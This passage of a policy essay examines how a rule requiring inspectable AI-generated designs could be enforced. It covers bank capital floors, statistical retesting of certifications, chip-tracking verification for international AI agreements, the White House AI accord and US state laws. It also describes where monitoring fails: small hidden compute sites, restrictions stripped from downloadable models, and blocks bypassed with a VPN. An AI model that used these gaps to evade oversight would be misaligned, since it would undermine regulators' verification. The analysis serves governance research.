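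For loans, the proposal is stricter about opaque models than a floor would be, since a bank's model could no longer reduce its capital requirement at all. However, banks could still use their own rating systems to decide which companies are safe enough for a lower risk weight. The agencies estimate that the proposal alone would raise the main capital requirement of the nine largest groups by 1.4%, but that the requirement would fall by 4.8% once related changes are included.

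The US Basel III proposal has no start date. Without one, banks' risk teams will struggle to get the resources to prepare, according to Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

Competition seems to have affected the timing more than the floor. Britain and the EU both kept the floor at 72.5%, which fits the experience with aircraft wings, where a number everybody can check has been hard to change. But one country's delay gave another a reason to wait, and nearly a decade after the agreement the British rules had still not taken effect. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes national versions so different that international banks have to comply with several at once. Governments that agreed on a cap for unexplained designs would do better to set, along with the percentage, a start date that doesn't depend on what the others do.

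### Between states

A country with a large market can require a certificate for imports without waiting for a treaty. Two countries that do this could save work by accepting each other's certificates, but each would then depend on the other's reviewers, as most of the world once depended on the FAA. They could reduce the risk of relying on mistaken approvals by retesting a random sample of the designs the other has approved. If British reviewers retest 59 randomly chosen designs that American reviewers have passed and none fails, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the American approvals were wrong. If each retest takes two engineers two days, the whole sample takes about one engineer-year.

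Mutual retesting works for products that cross a border, but enforcing limits on what a state does at home would need something closer to arms control. Researchers published several detailed studies of how to verify AI agreements in 2025 and 2026, and most of them rely on tracking computer chips. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three come from security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three come from intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The three technical kinds still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined cheat.

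Some simpler methods are closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted server could check where a chip is by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres and chip factories as possible now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

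Koopmanschap and Barten examine which part of such a system would fail first as AI needs less computing. They expect inspectors to keep control of known data centres and to be able to track new chips from the few factories that make them. Finding hidden chips is the hardest part. Satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its survey of large sites located the buildings that house only 15% of the chips.

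Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, such as training a leading model. This limit is a serious problem for a rule on designs, because using a trained model to design one radar antenna takes far less computing. Chip monitoring might confirm that a large developer had trained its model with a restriction built in, but it would not reveal what a small laboratory was designing.

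If states don't trust the monitoring, they can fall back on cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort, they might switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. They would then lose the chips' economic benefits, which no government is likely to give up to keep designs understandable.

Inspecting designs would be more intrusive than inspecting nuclear missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a treaty on medium-range missiles used a detector to distinguish types of missile by the neutrons they gave off, without taking the missiles apart. The prediction test also gives a measurable result, but only after engineers have studied the whole design, and no state would let a rival do that with a weapon.

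### What exists already

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

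Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company later agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check, and the audits themselves have no deadline. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it.

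California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with more force. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the first two, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the third.

| Measure | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal checks, an outside auditor and board oversight |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
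| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |

None of these measures requires anyone to understand what a generator designs. The accord addresses dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. But parts of the laws would help enforce an inspectable-design rule. California's whistleblower protection could cover an engineer who reports a hidden generator, and an Illinois auditor already inside a company could check its search records against their hashes.

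The laws also apply only to the largest developers. New York's covers those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small firm with an excellent generator for radio filters would be exempt. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. That may be enough to get companies to file reports on time, but it would hardly deter one from selling a chip 20% better than its rivals'.

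Federal officials show little interest in going further. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord does say that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

### What stays out of reach

Even a well-funded regulator with all these powers would miss some designs, most clearly military ones. A government can require its weapons engineers to understand what they build, and has good reason to, since a radar that fails for unknown reasons endangers its operators. But no foreign inspector could confirm that it had imposed this requirement. A state that feared a rival's unexplained weapons would have to rely on intelligence agencies, which might learn that a weapon existed but not whether anyone understood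 it.

Companies also use designs that they never sell. Google's scheduling rule runs only in Google's data centres, so if it had been an unreadable neural network, it would not have passed through a factory, permit office or customs post. An auditor with access to the company's systems could find such a program if the law required the search and the auditor learned where to look from a whistleblower or a log.

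Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can remove restrictions built into the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Checks on physical products would still work, since an aviation regulator can test a bracket whichever model designed it. But they would not stop someone from using a copied model to design a machine for a private workshop, such as a cheap fusion generator in a garage.

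Software is the largest gap in enforcement because it needs no factory and can reach customers without passing through an app store or a port. A state could fine a foreign developer that has offices or bank accounts on its territory. If the developer has neither, the state can block its website, but customers can bypass the block with a VPN, and anyone who downloads the program can share copies with others.
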